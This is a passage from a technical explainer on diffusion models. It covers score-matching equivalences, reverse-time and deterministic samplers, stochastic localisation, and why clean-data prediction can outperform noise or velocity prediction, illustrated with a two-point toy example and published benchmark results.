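| Network's output | Clean data | Noise | Score |
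|---|---|---|---|
| x̂ | x̂ | (y − x̂)/σ | (x̂ − y)/σ² |
| ε̂ | y − σε̂ | ε̂ | −ε̂/σ |
| Ŝ | y + σ²Ŝ | −σŜ | Ŝ |
| v̂ | (y + σv̂)/(1 + σ) | (y − v̂)/(1 + σ) | (v̂ − y)/(σ(1 + σ)) |

For the two-point data at y = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the ideal estimate of x is 0.96, which corresponds to a noise estimate of −0.93 and a score of 1.86.

The conversions also change the size of errors. An error in x̂ is 1/σ² times as large in the score, so at σ = 0.01 it is 10,000 times as large. Song and Ermon noticed that the outputs of well-trained score networks grow roughly in proportion to 1/σ, and multiplied the squared error by σ² to keep the losses at different noise levels similar in size. With ε̂ = −σŜ, this gives

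σ² · ‖Ŝ + ε/σ‖² = ‖ε − ε̂‖²

The right-hand side is the unweighted noise loss of Ho and colleagues. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* uses this equivalence to treat both models as the same kind of model.

Ho and colleagues had to depart from the variational bound to get their best images, but the loss they ended up with is an ordinary sum of score-matching losses. This favours the score view, although the view does not explain why those particular weights work so well, since Song and Ermon also chose their σ² weighting by a rule of thumb.

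### A different field for each noise level

A diffusion network is sometimes said to learn "the score of the data", but it learns the score of noised data, and the field can change completely from one noise level to another. In the two-point example, the score at y = 0 is always zero by symmetry. Its slope there is

(1 − σ²)/σ⁴

which is about −0.19 at σ = 2 and +12 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 2, the arrows on both sides of the centre point inwards. At σ = 0.5, they point outwards, towards the data points. The same y = 0.5 has a score of −0.09 at the higher noise level and +1.86 at the lower one.

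The slope changes sign at σ = 1, where the noised density changes from one hump to two. (Raya and Ambrogioni found a critical level of 1.19 for this data set, but their process also shrinks the data, which adds an outward push to the reverse process.) The clean data are two separate points, so they have no score. Song and Ermon note that when clean data have a smooth density, the score of the noised data is close to the clean score only if the noise is small.

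Dieleman links high noise levels to large features in images. A face that fills the picture may still be faintly visible under heavy noise because the noise averages out over its many pixels, while a small face in the background disappears. The score at a high noise level therefore mostly reflects large-scale structure, and finer details only matter at lower levels.

### How the score reverses a small step

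Suppose that one step of the forward process raises the noise variance by a small amount Δ, from s² to σ², so that y = z + √Δ · noise. By Bayes' rule, the density of the earlier sample z given y is proportional to

p_s(z) · exp(−‖y − z‖²/2Δ)

For small Δ, only values of z close to y matter, and over such a short distance log p_s is almost a straight line whose gradient is the score. Multiplying the Gaussian factor by the exponential of a straight line moves its centre but leaves its width unchanged. The reverse transition is therefore approximately Gaussian, with

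mean = y + Δ · score

variance = Δ

The forward step has no preferred direction, but the reverse step moves towards denser regions because a sample is more likely to have come from a place that had many samples. The reverse step's mean is the one from the previous section, with Tweedie's formula substituted and the score evaluated at noise level σ.

In a single step, the noise moves the sample much farther than the score does. With Δ = 0.0001 and a score of 1.86, the score moves the sample by about 0.0002, while the noise typically moves it by 0.01. But the random movements partly cancel, so over 1,000 such steps they add up to about 0.3, while the score would move the sample by about 0.19 if it stayed the same.

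In the limit of ever smaller steps, the chain becomes a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous random motion by its drift and its noise. Anderson (1982), in *Reverse-time diffusion equation models*, showed that most processes of this kind have a reverse-time version. If the forward process has drift f and noise of strength g, the reverse equation is

dy = [f − g² · score] dt + g · (fresh noise)

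Here time runs backwards, so dt is negative and the sample moves along the score. The model's designer chooses f and g, so only the score depends on the data. According to an archive entry for Anderson's drafts, the paper was originally about reducing noise in signals and received little attention for about 40 years.

### A random and a deterministic sampler

The same score can also drive a sampler with no randomness after the starting point. McAllester (2023), in *On the Mathematics of Diffusion Models*, explains it by comparing the density of the noised data with perfume spreading through a room. Each molecule moves at random, but overall the perfume flows from high to low concentration. The concentration would change in exactly the same way if every molecule instead moved smoothly, with velocity −½ · score. Running this smooth motion backwards gives a deterministic sampler:

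deterministic step: z = y + ½Δ · score

random step: z = y + Δ · score + √Δ · fresh noise

The random sampler moves twice as far along the score as the deterministic one because its fresh noise spreads the samples out again. Half of the movement compensates for that noise, and the other half undoes the forward step. A sampler between these two, which adds fresh noise with variance λ²Δ, has to move by ½(1 + λ²)Δ · score.

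With the exact score and very small steps, all these samplers produce the same distribution at every noise level. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the equations for general forward processes, in which the deterministic version again halves the score term and adds no noise.

The two samplers' individual runs are quite different, however. In the two-point example, the random sampler ends at +1 73 per cent of the time when it starts from y = 0.5 at σ = 1. The deterministic sampler always ends at +1 from there, because the score is zero at the centre and the sample cannot cross the centre. Over all starting points, each sampler produces +1 half of the time. In the forward process, about 16 per cent of samples at σ = 1 have the opposite sign to the clean x they came from. The random sampler reproduces this proportion, while for the deterministic sampler it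 is zero.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* compared the two kinds of sampler on CIFAR-10, using both with each of two trained networks. One network was trained with a forward process that shrinks the data while adding noise, as in the model of Ho and colleagues, and the other with a process that only adds noise, as in Song and Ermon's. The last column shows the results when each step is followed by one Langevin move at the same noise level, using the same network.

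| Forward process | Sampler | FID, 1,000 steps | FID, 2,000 steps | FID, 1,000 steps with Langevin moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the data | Random | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.21 |
| Shrinks the data | Deterministic | 3.59 | 3.23 | 3.06 |
| Only adds noise | Random | 4.98 | 4.88 | 3.62 |
| Only adds noise | Deterministic | 15.41 | 10.54 | 3.51 |

For the first network, the two samplers are practically equal at 2,000 steps, as the theory predicts. For the second, the deterministic sampler is much worse, but adding the Langevin moves makes it as good as the other sampler. This suggests that its samples had drifted from the intended distribution at each noise level, and that the score was accurate enough to correct them. Langevin moves without the gradual steps give an FID of about 20 for both networks.

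The deterministic sampler also gives a complete probability model, contrary to the argument that only a chain of transitions does. The sampler maps each starting point to exactly one image, so the density of an image can be computed from how much the sampler stretches or squeezes the space around the trajectory leading to it. For the model of Ho and colleagues, this calculation gave 3.28 bits per colour value, compared with the bound of 3.75, although the two calculations treat the pixel values slightly differently.

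Scores are also easy to combine. By Bayes' rule, the score of noised images of horses is the score of all noised images plus the gradient of log P(horse | y), where y is the noised image. A classifier trained on noised images can supply the second term. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and their co-authors used this method to generate images of horses and cars with a network trained without labels.

### Does the network fix a process?

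The main argument for the score view relies on these results. The same trained network can work with a random sampler, a deterministic sampler or Langevin dynamics, so it cannot by itself specify one particular reverse process. Song and Ermon already described their training and sampling methods as "decoupled from each other".

A defender of the reverse-process view can reply that the researcher also chooses a forward process, which together with the score determines the reverse process. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) describes the random model as "jointly defined" by the score network, the starting distribution and the forward process. Given the exact score and a forward process that adds fresh noise at every moment, Anderson's equation yields exactly one random reversal. Its full trajectories have the same distribution as the forward trajectories played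 backwards. The deterministic sampler matches only the distribution at each noise level, so it is not a reversal in this stronger sense.

This reply is correct, but it relies on information that is not in the training loss. The loss only uses pairs of a clean sample and a noised one, at one noise level at a time. Suppose the forward process drew ε once for each photograph and then gradually increased σ, so that every sample moved away from x in a straight line instead of along the jagged path of Brownian motion, which comes from adding fresh noise at every moment. The pairs at each noise level would still have the same distribution, so training would produce the same network, and nobody could tell from its weights which forward process the researcher had in mind. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* used this freedom in choosing the forward process to design faster samplers.

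## The view that the network estimates a hidden sample: stochastic localisation

A diffusion sampler is usually derived by reversing a process that adds noise. Stochastic localisation instead starts with a hidden clean sample x and an observer who receives more and more evidence about x. Simulating that evidence gives the same sampler without reversing a process.

The mathematics of stochastic localisation comes from geometry. Eldan (2012) constructed the process in *Thin Shell Implies Spectral Gap up to Polylog* while studying how to cut a high-dimensional convex body in two with as little surface as possible. The process shrinks a probability distribution to a single point in small random steps. El Alaoui and Montanari (2021) showed in *An Information-Theoretic View of Stochastic Localization* that it describes what an observer knows about a hidden x seen through a noisy channel. El Alaoui,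 Montanari and Sellke (2022) turned it into a sampling algorithm in *Sampling from the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Gibbs measure via algorithmic stochastic localization*, and Montanari connected it with diffusion models in 2023.

### Evidence that accumulates

Let W(t) be a Brownian motion that starts at zero. Over any short time δ, it changes by √δ times a fresh standard Gaussian number. The observation process is

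Y(t) = t·x + W(t)

In each short interval, Y changes by xδ plus noise of typical size √δ. One interval says very little about x: for x = 1 and δ = 0.01, the signal is 0.01 and the noise is typically 0.1. But the signals all point the same way and add up to t·x, while the noise partly cancels and grows only like √t. Dividing by t gives

Y(t)/t = x + W(t)/t

W(t) has variance t, so the noise W(t)/t has variance t/t² = 1/t. Y(t)/t is therefore the noised sample y = x + σε, with σ² = 1/t. The noise level σ is 2 at t = 0.25 and 0.1 at t = 100. The range that Karras and colleagues use, from σ = 80 down to σ = 0.002, corresponds to t from 0.00016 to 250,000. t measures the amount of evidence, so it rises as the noise level falls.

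### Reweighting the data distribution

Suppose the observer knows the data distribution p(x) and has recorded every small change in Y. Given x, a change c over time δ has a Gaussian density proportional to exp(−‖c − xδ‖²/2δ). Expanding the square turns the exponent into

−‖c‖²/2δ + x·c − δ‖x‖²/2

The first part does not involve x. Multiplying the densities of all the changes adds up the exponents, the changes c sum to Y, and the intervals δ sum to t. Bayes' rule then gives

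p(x | Y) ∝ p(x) · exp(x·Y − t‖x‖²/2)

The formula contains only the current Y and t. Y's earlier path adds no information about x, so a denoiser needs only one noised sample and its noise level as input.

The posterior is the data distribution reweighted by a Gaussian in x, centred on Y/t with variance 1/t. As t grows, the Gaussian narrows and its centre approaches the hidden sample, so the posterior shrinks to a point, hence the name "localisation". El Alaoui and Montanari bound the average posterior variance by comparing the posterior mean with Y/t, which estimates the hidden sample with a mean squared error of 1/t per coordinate. The posterior mean has the lowest possible mean squared error, so its error, which equals the average posterior variance, is at most 1/t per coordinate.

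### Why the expected belief never changes

Each new piece of evidence changes the observer's belief about x, but the expected value of that belief stays the same. Suppose that, in many runs with the two-point data, the observer currently gives x = +1 a probability of 73 per cent. Then x is +1 in 73 per cent of those runs. After more evidence, the beliefs differ from run to run. x is +1 in 90 per cent of the runs where the belief is now 90 per cent, and in 40 per cent of the runs where it is now 40 per cent. The average of the new beliefs is therefore the share of all these runs with x = +1, which is still 73 per cent.

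Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The same argument applies to the probability of any set of clean samples and to the posterior mean.

Localisation produces correct samples because the expected probability of every set stays the same throughout, as El Alaoui and colleagues explain. At t = 0 there is no evidence, so the posterior is the data distribution. At the end, the posterior puts all its probability on one point. That point therefore falls in each set with the same probability as a sample from the data distribution. For example, if one photograph in ten shows a horse, about one run in ten will end at one that does.

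### Running the process without the hidden sample

So far the construction looks circular, because simulating Y = t·x + W requires a clean sample x, which is what the sampler is supposed to produce.

The way out is to look at the next change in Y from the position of someone who does not know x. The change is xδ plus noise, with x distributed according to the posterior. Its mean is m(Y, t)δ, where m is the posterior mean, and its variance in each coordinate is

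δ + δ² · Var(x | Y)

For small δ the second term is negligible, and the change is almost exactly Gaussian with mean mδ and variance δ. In the two-point example at t = 0, with δ = 0.01, the true change is +0.01 or −0.01 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Replacing ±0.01 by its average, zero, lowers the total standard deviation from 0.1005 to 0.1. A computer can therefore start at Y = 0 and repeat

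Y ← Y + m(Y, t) · δ + √δ · fresh noise

As the steps shrink, this becomes the localisation equation

dY = m(Y, t) dt + dB

where B is a Brownian motion. Montanari presents this as a classical fact about stochastic processes, which holds whenever the data have finite variance. The equation reproduces the distribution of whole trajectories of t·x + W, and not only their distribution at each t. *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (2023) points out the practical benefit, which is that the simulation needs access to the function m but not to x.

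That function is the ideal denoiser, applied to y = Y/t at noise level 1/√t, so a trained diffusion network can estimate it. Time runs only forwards in both the derivation and the algorithm. Montanari and Vu (2026) adopt this formulation in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* and note that it needs no time reversal.

The sampler stops at some large time T and returns either Y/T or the last estimate m(Y, T). *Stochastic Localization via Iterative Posterior Sampling* (2024) explains that the choice hardly matters, because by then almost all of the posterior lies very close to Y/T.

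El Alaoui and colleagues used the method, without a neural network or training data, to sample from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a physical model of n magnetic spins, each +1 or −1, with random interactions. The relative probability of any two configurations is easy to compute, but drawing a configuration with the right probability is hard. Their algorithm estimates m from the interactions by an iterative calculation, moves Y as above, and then rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1. They proved that it samples approximately correctly for inverse temperatures below 1/2, in a number of operations proportional to n². Earlier guarantees covered only inverse temperatures below 1/4, although they used a stricter measure of accuracy. In this approach, sampling reduces to repeatedly estimating a mean, which can be done with a formula, an iterative algorithm or a network.

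### Two different Brownian motions

The noise B in the localisation equation is not the noise W that hides x. Both equations describe the same small change in Y, so x dt + dW = m dt + dB, and therefore

dB = dW + (x − m) dt

Each change in B is the change in Y minus the part the observer could have predicted. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) calls this the "surprise" in the observations. It consists of the noise W plus the observer's error in estimating x.

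In the two-point example, m is zero at the start. If x = +1, the first changes in B average +δ, while those in W average zero. Anyone who knew x would see B drift upwards until m came close to 1. An observer who sees only Y cannot detect this drift, because x = −1 is equally likely and would produce a downward drift. To that observer, B is a Brownian motion.

The observer can also calculate B by subtracting the accumulated predictions from Y. Calculating W requires knowing x, since W = Y − tx.

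During training, the program draws x first and then adds noise to it, so the network does estimate a hidden sample. During generation, the program draws the increments of B, and there is no x yet. Montanari and Vu state that with the ideal m, each run can be written as Y = t·x + W, where x follows the data distribution and W is a Brownian motion independent of it. But x is the limit of Y/t, so both x and W depend on noise that the program has not yet drawn. For generation, "estimating a hidden sample" therefore means that the trajectories have the same statistics as if x had been there from the start.

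### One run with two data points

In the two-point data set, ‖x‖² is 1 for both points, so the term t‖x‖²/2 cancels from the posterior. That leaves

P(x = +1 | Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2Y))

m = tanh(Y)

These are the earlier formulas with Y in place of y/σ². To follow one run by hand, we take large steps of δ = 0.25, so √δ = 0.5, and suppose the twelve Gaussian draws are −0.9, 0.3, 1.4, 0.8, −0.6, 1.1, 0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.7.

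In the first step m is zero, so only the noise moves Y, by 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.45. In the second, m is −0.42, which moves Y by −0.11, and the noise moves it by +0.15. The table also shows some later steps.

| t | σ | Y | y = Y/t | Belief in +1 | Posterior mean m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | −0.45 | −1.80 | 0.29 | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | −0.41 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
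| 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 2.55 | 1.02 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 3.24 | 1.08 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

At t = 0.25, the evidence favours −1, but the martingale property implies that about 29 per cent of runs passing through this point end at +1, as this one does. At t = 3, only about one in 650 runs at the same position as this one would end at −1.

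The table also gives both Brownian motions at t = 3. The twelve draws sum to 3.5, so B = 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75. If the run ends at x = +1, then W = 3.24 − 3 = 0.24. The difference of 1.51 is the accumulated error of the posterior mean, and most of this error comes from the first few steps.

The belief settles because the same surprise changes it less and less. Lu derives that a small change in the posterior mean equals the posterior variance times the surprise, which is the change in B. For the two-point data, the variance is 1 − m². At Y = 0 the variance is 1, so a surprise of 0.1 moves the mean by about 0.1. At the end of the table the variance is 0.006, so the same surprise moves the mean by only 0.0006.

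Eldan described the process in a similar way, as repeatedly multiplying the distribution by a random linear function that equals 1 at its centre of mass. In the version used here, which leaves out a rescaling from the original, one small step multiplies the probability of each x by

1 + (x − m) · (change in B)

If +1 and −1 start out equally likely, a change of 0.1 in B raises the probability of +1 to 0.55 and lowers that of −1 to 0.45. The probabilities still add up to 1 because x − m averages to zero over the posterior. Their expected values also stay the same because the change in B averages to zero.

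### The same process as the reverse diffusion

A change of variables turns the localisation sampler into the standard reverse diffusion. Divide Y by t to get back to the noised sample y. One step of size δ lowers the noise variance from σ² = 1/t to s² = 1/(t + δ), and Δ = σ² − s² is the size of the drop. Substituting these into the update for Y gives, with no further approximation,

new y = y + Δ · (m − y)/σ² + √(Δ · s²/σ²) · fresh noise

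By Tweedie's formula, (m − y)/σ² is the score. The sample therefore moves by Δ times the score, as in the reverse diffusion. The variance of the fresh noise is Δ · s²/σ², which approaches Δ as the steps shrink.

Ho and colleagues tried two variances, the smaller of which is Δ · s²/σ². With that variance, their sampler and the localisation sampler do the same arithmetic, apart from a rescaling, at every step and not only in the limit.

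The starting points also agree. A diffusion sampler that starts from pure noise at σ = 80 starts at t = 0.00016. The noise in Y then has a standard deviation of only 0.0125, so Y is close to zero, where the localisation process starts.

Ho and colleagues' forward process also shrinks the data. If Z is the noised sample in the continuous-time version of that process, the change of variables is

Y = √(t(1 + t)) · Z

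*Perspectives on Stochastic Localization* (Shi, Tian and Zhang, 2025) proves the equivalence by substituting this into the localisation equation and obtaining the reverse diffusion equation term by term.

The equivalence covers only the random sampler, not the deterministic one. As t decreases, Y/t is a clean sample to which Brownian motion keeps adding fresh noise, so the localisation process corresponds to Anderson's random reversal. The objection that a trained network does not by itself determine a process therefore applies to localisation too.

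### Other ways to reveal x

Localisation makes it easier to see what other processes are possible. Montanari requires that each earlier observation be a degraded version of the later ones, so that it adds no further information about x, and that all the observations together determine x. The posterior is then a martingale that ends at a single point. The observation Y does not have to be a noisy copy of x, or even have the same number of coordinates.

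In the erasure scheme, each coordinate of x starts out blank, and the process reveals its exact value at a random time between 0 and 1. The corresponding sampler fills in the coordinates one by one, drawing each from its distribution given those already filled in. If the order is fixed, this is ordinary sequential sampling, which most language models use to write text.

The network must learn more for erasure than for Gaussian noise. A pixel whose expected value is grey may be certain to be grey, or it may be equally likely to be black or white. The mean is the same in both cases. That is enough for short Gaussian steps, but a sampler that reveals the whole pixel at once needs a probability for each value. Whether the posterior mean is the right thing to learn therefore depends on the kind of evidence.

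Another scheme adds linear measurements:

Y(t) = t·A·x + W(t)

The fixed matrix A can have more rows than x has coordinates. *Posterior Sampling in High Dimension via Diffusion Processes* (2023) uses observations of this form to sample the unknown parameters of a statistical model. For images, A might contain one row for each pixel and an extra row that computes a large multiple of the average brightness. The sampler moves Y according to A times the posterior mean of x. Y ends close to t·A·x, from which least squares recovers the image.

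The extra row changes the order in which the features of an image settle. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the pixel observations together measure the average brightness with a noise variance of 1/(10,000t). An extra row with weight 1,000 measures it with a variance of 1/(1,000,000t). The overall brightness therefore settles at about a hundredth of the t, when the individual pixels are still much noisier. Montanari tested changes of this kind on toy data and also showed that any two observation schemes can run side by side as a single scheme.

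Time reversal could lead to the same samplers. Montanari acknowledges that it is just as general, since any sampling procedure reverses some way of adding noise. Localisation has the advantage of suggesting different schemes, because a useful sequence of measurements is often easier to design than a useful way to destroy an image.

### Where the choice between samples comes from

In the two-point run, the network's first output is zero, the average of the two data points, so it favours neither. The random draws determine which point the run ends at. If every draw had the opposite sign and the network were the same, Y would follow the mirror image of the path in the table and the run would end at −1.

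Once the noise has moved Y away from zero, the network's output, tanh(Y), has the same sign as Y and so always pushes it further from zero. If the sampler added only noise, Y would be a plain Brownian motion, which keeps returning to zero, and the belief would never settle.

With photographs, the random draws gradually narrow down the possible images. In the deterministic sampler, the random starting point determines the image. The localisation process always starts at Y = 0, so without fresh noise the two-point sampler would stay there and return 0, which is not a data point.

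## Which noise can be predicted and which cannot

No network can predict the random draws that decide where a localisation run ends. Ho and colleagues trained a network to predict a different kind of noise, and it worked well enough to generate photographs. The two cases differ in the input the network has when it makes its prediction.

### Three kinds of noise

Under squared error, the best prediction of any noise is its average given the network's input. If the noise is independent of the input, that average is zero. Suppose a network receives a clean photograph x and must predict the noise ε that will be added to it. The photograph contains no information about ε, so the best output is zero for every pixel value. The squared error is then 1 per pixel value, the full variance of the noise, and neither a larger network nor longer training can reduce it.

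Noise that is already mixed into the input is partly predictable. In the two-point data set, y = 2 at σ = 1 can arise in two ways: from x = +1 with ε = 1, or from x = −1 with ε = 3. The second needs a much rarer draw, so its probability is only 0.018. The average of ε is therefore 1.036, which is what the general formula gives:

E[ε | y] = −σ · score

This is the noise that diffusion networks learn to predict.

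The sampler's fresh noise is also unpredictable. A random-number generator produces it independently of the current y, so the best prediction of it from y is zero. The network doesn't need to predict it, because the sampler only has to draw from a Gaussian whose variance is already known. Strasman (2026), in *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models*, warns against treating this noise as the same noise that the forward process added. The sampler simulates a new trajectory with the right statistics rather than retracing an old one. The deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise.

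### The noise of one forward step

Each step of the forward process adds noise that is independent of the sample it is added to. If that noise is unpredictable, it is unclear how a network could learn to remove it.

The answer is that the network sees the sample after the step. Write one step as y = z + √Δ · n, where n is standard Gaussian noise and Δ is the variance that the step adds. The noise n is independent of z, but y contains n, so a large y is slightly more likely if n was positive. The best prediction is

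E[n | y] = −√Δ · score

For standard Gaussian data at σ = 1, y has a variance of 2. The noise n from a last step with Δ = 0.01 contributes only 0.01 of that 2, so only 0.5 per cent of the variance of n can be predicted from y, compared with 50 per cent for the total noise ε.

Both figures are correct because small predictions add up. Suppose 100 such steps produced the noise, so that ε is 0.1 times the sum of their 100 draws. At y = 2, the score is −1 and the best prediction for each draw is 0.1, which is tiny compared with the draw's standard deviation of about 1. The prediction is the same for all 100 draws, so the best prediction for ε is 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1. The total noise was therefore probably positive, even though y gives almost no information about any one step.

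### The error that no network can avoid

The error left over by the best prediction has a simple formula for standard Gaussian data. The ideal noise prediction is σy/(1 + σ²), and its average square is σ²/(1 + σ²). The average square of ε is 1, and the difference is the unavoidable error:

1/(1 + σ²)

Multiplying by σ² gives the unavoidable error in x. For the two-point data at σ = 1, the error is 1 minus the average of tanh(1 + Z), where Z is standard Gaussian. Numerical integration gives an error of 0.4496. The table compares the two data sets, which have the same mean and variance.

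| σ | Error in ε, Gaussian data | Error in ε, two-point data | Error in x, Gaussian data | Error in x, two-point data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At σ = 2, the noise hides the shape of the data, so it is almost equally hard to predict for both data sets. At σ = 0.5, we can usually tell from y which of the two points it came from, and x and y together determine ε. Gaussian data have no gaps between possible values of x, so a small amount of noise is difficult to distinguish from ordinary variation in x.

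A training loss above zero is therefore not a sign of failure. On the Gaussian data, a noise-prediction loss of 0.8 at σ = 0.5 is the lowest possible, but a loss of 0.4 at σ = 2 is twice the minimum at that noise level, so comparing only the losses would rank the two results in the wrong order.

For real images the minimum has no formula, but Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate it from the training set in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*. For clean-data prediction, the minimum is the average squared length of the clean images minus that of the posterior mean. The posterior mean for one noised image is a weighted average over all the training images, which takes too long to calculate exactly on a large data set, so Xu and colleagues use random subsets. At low noise almost all the weight falls on the original image, so they include it in each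 subset and correct for the resulting bias.

Subtracting the minimum possible loss from the actual loss shows how much a network can still improve at each noise level. Xu and colleagues used this gap to design a training schedule that improved FID by 2 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 7 to 25 per cent on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. In models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the gap followed a power law more closely than the raw loss did.

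They do not recommend closing the gap completely, since a network that reached the minimum for its training set might have overfitted. How much error is unavoidable depends on the distribution the images come from. A network that has memorised the training images can predict the noise in them better than any network could predict the noise in new photographs.

### One small step of the sampler

In the earlier two-point example, the score at y = 2 and σ = 1 is tanh(2) − 2 = −1.036. If the sampler lowers the noise variance by 0.01, the score shifts the mean by −0.010, to 1.990, while the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise is about ten times as large as the shift, so about 46 per cent of the steps from this point go up, away from both data points.

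The shifts still determine the outcome because they are systematic, while the random draws have no preferred direction. The effect can be calculated exactly for Gaussian data. At σ = 1, the noised samples have a variance of 2, and one step with Δ = 0.01 should bring it to 1.99. The shift multiplies y by 0.995, which lowers the variance to 1.98, and the fresh noise then adds 0.01. Without the shift, the variance would rise to 2.01, and by the end of the run it would be 3 rather than the data's variance of 1.

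The shift must be the right size as well as in the right direction. Half the shift would only balance the fresh noise, as Strasman shows, so the first step would leave the variance at 2.00. As σ falls, the score becomes stronger and the variance shrinks, but too slowly. With very small steps, it would end at about 1.69. Halving the shift changes each step by about 0.005, much smaller than the noise of 0.1, but it makes the final variance 69 per cent too large.

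This is why the network's small, predictable part of the noise has to be accurate. The much larger random part takes care of itself.

### Why clean data can be easier to predict

A noise target can be predictable in principle and still be hard for a real network. The reason becomes clear when the data vary by different amounts in different directions. If Gaussian data have variance λ in some direction, the unavoidable error in ε along that direction is

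λ/(λ + σ²)

In a direction where the data do not vary, λ is zero and so is the error. If the data there are centred on zero, y contains only noise, and the network just has to copy its input by outputting y/σ.

Copying noise from a network's input to its output is harder in thousands of directions than in one. In Li and He's toy experiment, a small network failed to predict noise in 512 dimensions. If the hidden two-dimensional data were standard Gaussian, the unavoidable squared error at σ = 1 would be 1 in total, 0.5 for each of the two data directions. The noise in the other 510 directions is perfectly predictable. But the network's first layer reduces the 512 inputs to 256 numbers, which loses at least 256 directions of the noise. The best prediction in those directions is zero, so each adds 1 to the squared error, for a total of at least 256.

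Predicting x avoids the problem because the network has to keep only information about two directions. The conversion (y − x̂)/σ, applied outside the network, then recovers the noise from the original y.

Li and He found the same pattern in photographs. Their network, a plain Vision Transformer, cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by 768 numbers. For ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, each patch of 16 × 16 pixels also contains 768 colour values, so the network has no spare capacity. For 64 × 64 pictures, they used 4 × 4 patches, which contain only 48 values each. The table gives the FID for each kind of network output. The loss is always the squared error in the velocity.

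| Network's output | 768 values per patch | 48 values per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 8.62 | 3.55 |
| Noise | 372.38 | 3.63 |
| Velocity | 96.53 | 3.46 |

With small patches the choice hardly matters. With large ones, only clean-data prediction works.

Li and He ruled out two other explanations, loss weighting and the noise level used in training. Different targets usually imply different loss weights, so they tried all nine combinations of three outputs and three losses. Clean-data prediction worked with every loss (FID 8.62 to 10.45), and the other two outputs failed with every loss. Training on noisier images did not make them work either, and the FID for noise prediction stayed above 355.

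The clean-data model's FID improved by up to about 1.3 when the input layer compressed each patch from 768 values to between 32 and 512, and compressing it to 16 caused no collapse. A later version of the model still used 768 numbers to represent each patch, although the patches had grown to 12,288 values, and it reached an FID of 4.82 on 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images.

Li and He's explanation for these results is that photographs lie close to a low-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel values and noise does not. Luo, Huang and Yao (2026) object in *What kills v-prediction?* that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the ideal clean-data prediction is an average of photographs, which need not lie on that surface either.

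They examined the directions in which image patches vary, ordered from the most variance to the least. The variances span more than six orders of magnitude, so in most directions a noised patch is almost pure noise. When Luo and colleagues restricted both the images and the noise to the 128 directions with the most variance, velocity prediction was slightly better than clean-data prediction, with an FID of 34.0 against 35.0. With 384 directions it was worse, at 47.4 against 40.8, and with all 768 it failed, at 149.1 against 40.4. (They did not use guidance, which strengthens the influence of the class label during sampling, so their FIDs are higher than Li and He's.)

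In most layers of the failed velocity model, a linear formula could reconstruct the noisy input from the network's internal values, accounting for about 95 per cent of the input's variance. This suggests that the model failed because it was using much of its capacity to carry the noise from input to output.

If that is the problem, more capacity per patch or a shortcut should solve it, and both did. A larger network, with 1,024 numbers per patch instead of 768, lowered the FID for velocity prediction from 149.1 to 33.4, and patches of 8 × 8 pixels lowered it to 28.7. Luo and colleagues then added two small layers at the end of the network. The FID was 31.9 when these layers received the noisy image directly and 186.2 when they did not. With a further shortcut to the output, velocity prediction and clean-data prediction performed almost equally, at 28.0 and 28.5.

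These experiments support Li and He's practical advice for plain networks with large patches, but they narrow the explanation. A network can learn to predict noise or velocity, but only if it has enough room or a suitable shortcut to carry the whole input to the output.

*PixelU* (2026) describes a similar problem in terms of image detail. Clean photographs have very little variance at the finest scales, but a velocity target keeps the full variance of the noise there. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) considers models that generate the internal features of an image-recognition network instead of pixels. It estimates that these 1,024-dimensional features have an effective dimension of about 129, so most of a velocity target would again be noise that the model has to copy.

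At low noise levels, converting a clean-data prediction x̂ into a velocity or a score magnifies its errors. *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) therefore mixes clean-data and velocity prediction, using velocity mainly in the directions where the data vary most. In its text-to-image experiments, larger models benefited from using velocity prediction in more directions, as one would expect if model capacity is the limiting factor.

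### How a random target can shape what the network learns

The unpredictable part of the noise affects training, although it never appears in the ideal network's output. Each training pass uses a random target, (x − y)/σ², and the score is the average of these targets. With a finite number of passes, some of the randomness may remain in what the network learns.

Vastola (2025), in *Generalization Through Variance*, argues that this leftover randomness helps diffusion models generate new samples instead of copies of their training data. The argument starts from how unevenly the randomness is spread. In one dimension, the variance of the target given y is

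Var(x | y)/σ⁴

For the two-point data at σ = 0.5, the variance of the target given y is 16 at y = 0, halfway between the points, because the target may point strongly to either side. It is only 0.02 at y = 1, because the target is nearly always the same close to one of the points. A network trained on a limited number of targets will therefore tend to make its largest errors in the gaps between training examples.

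Vastola then calculates how such errors affect the samples. The calculation takes many networks, each trained on its own random draws, and averages the distributions they generate with a deterministic sampler. The result is approximately the distribution generated by a sampler that follows the networks' mean score but also receives random pushes. If the mean score is exactly that of the training set, only the pushes make the samples differ from the training examples. The pushes are related to the variance of the targets, so they tend to be strongest in the gaps.

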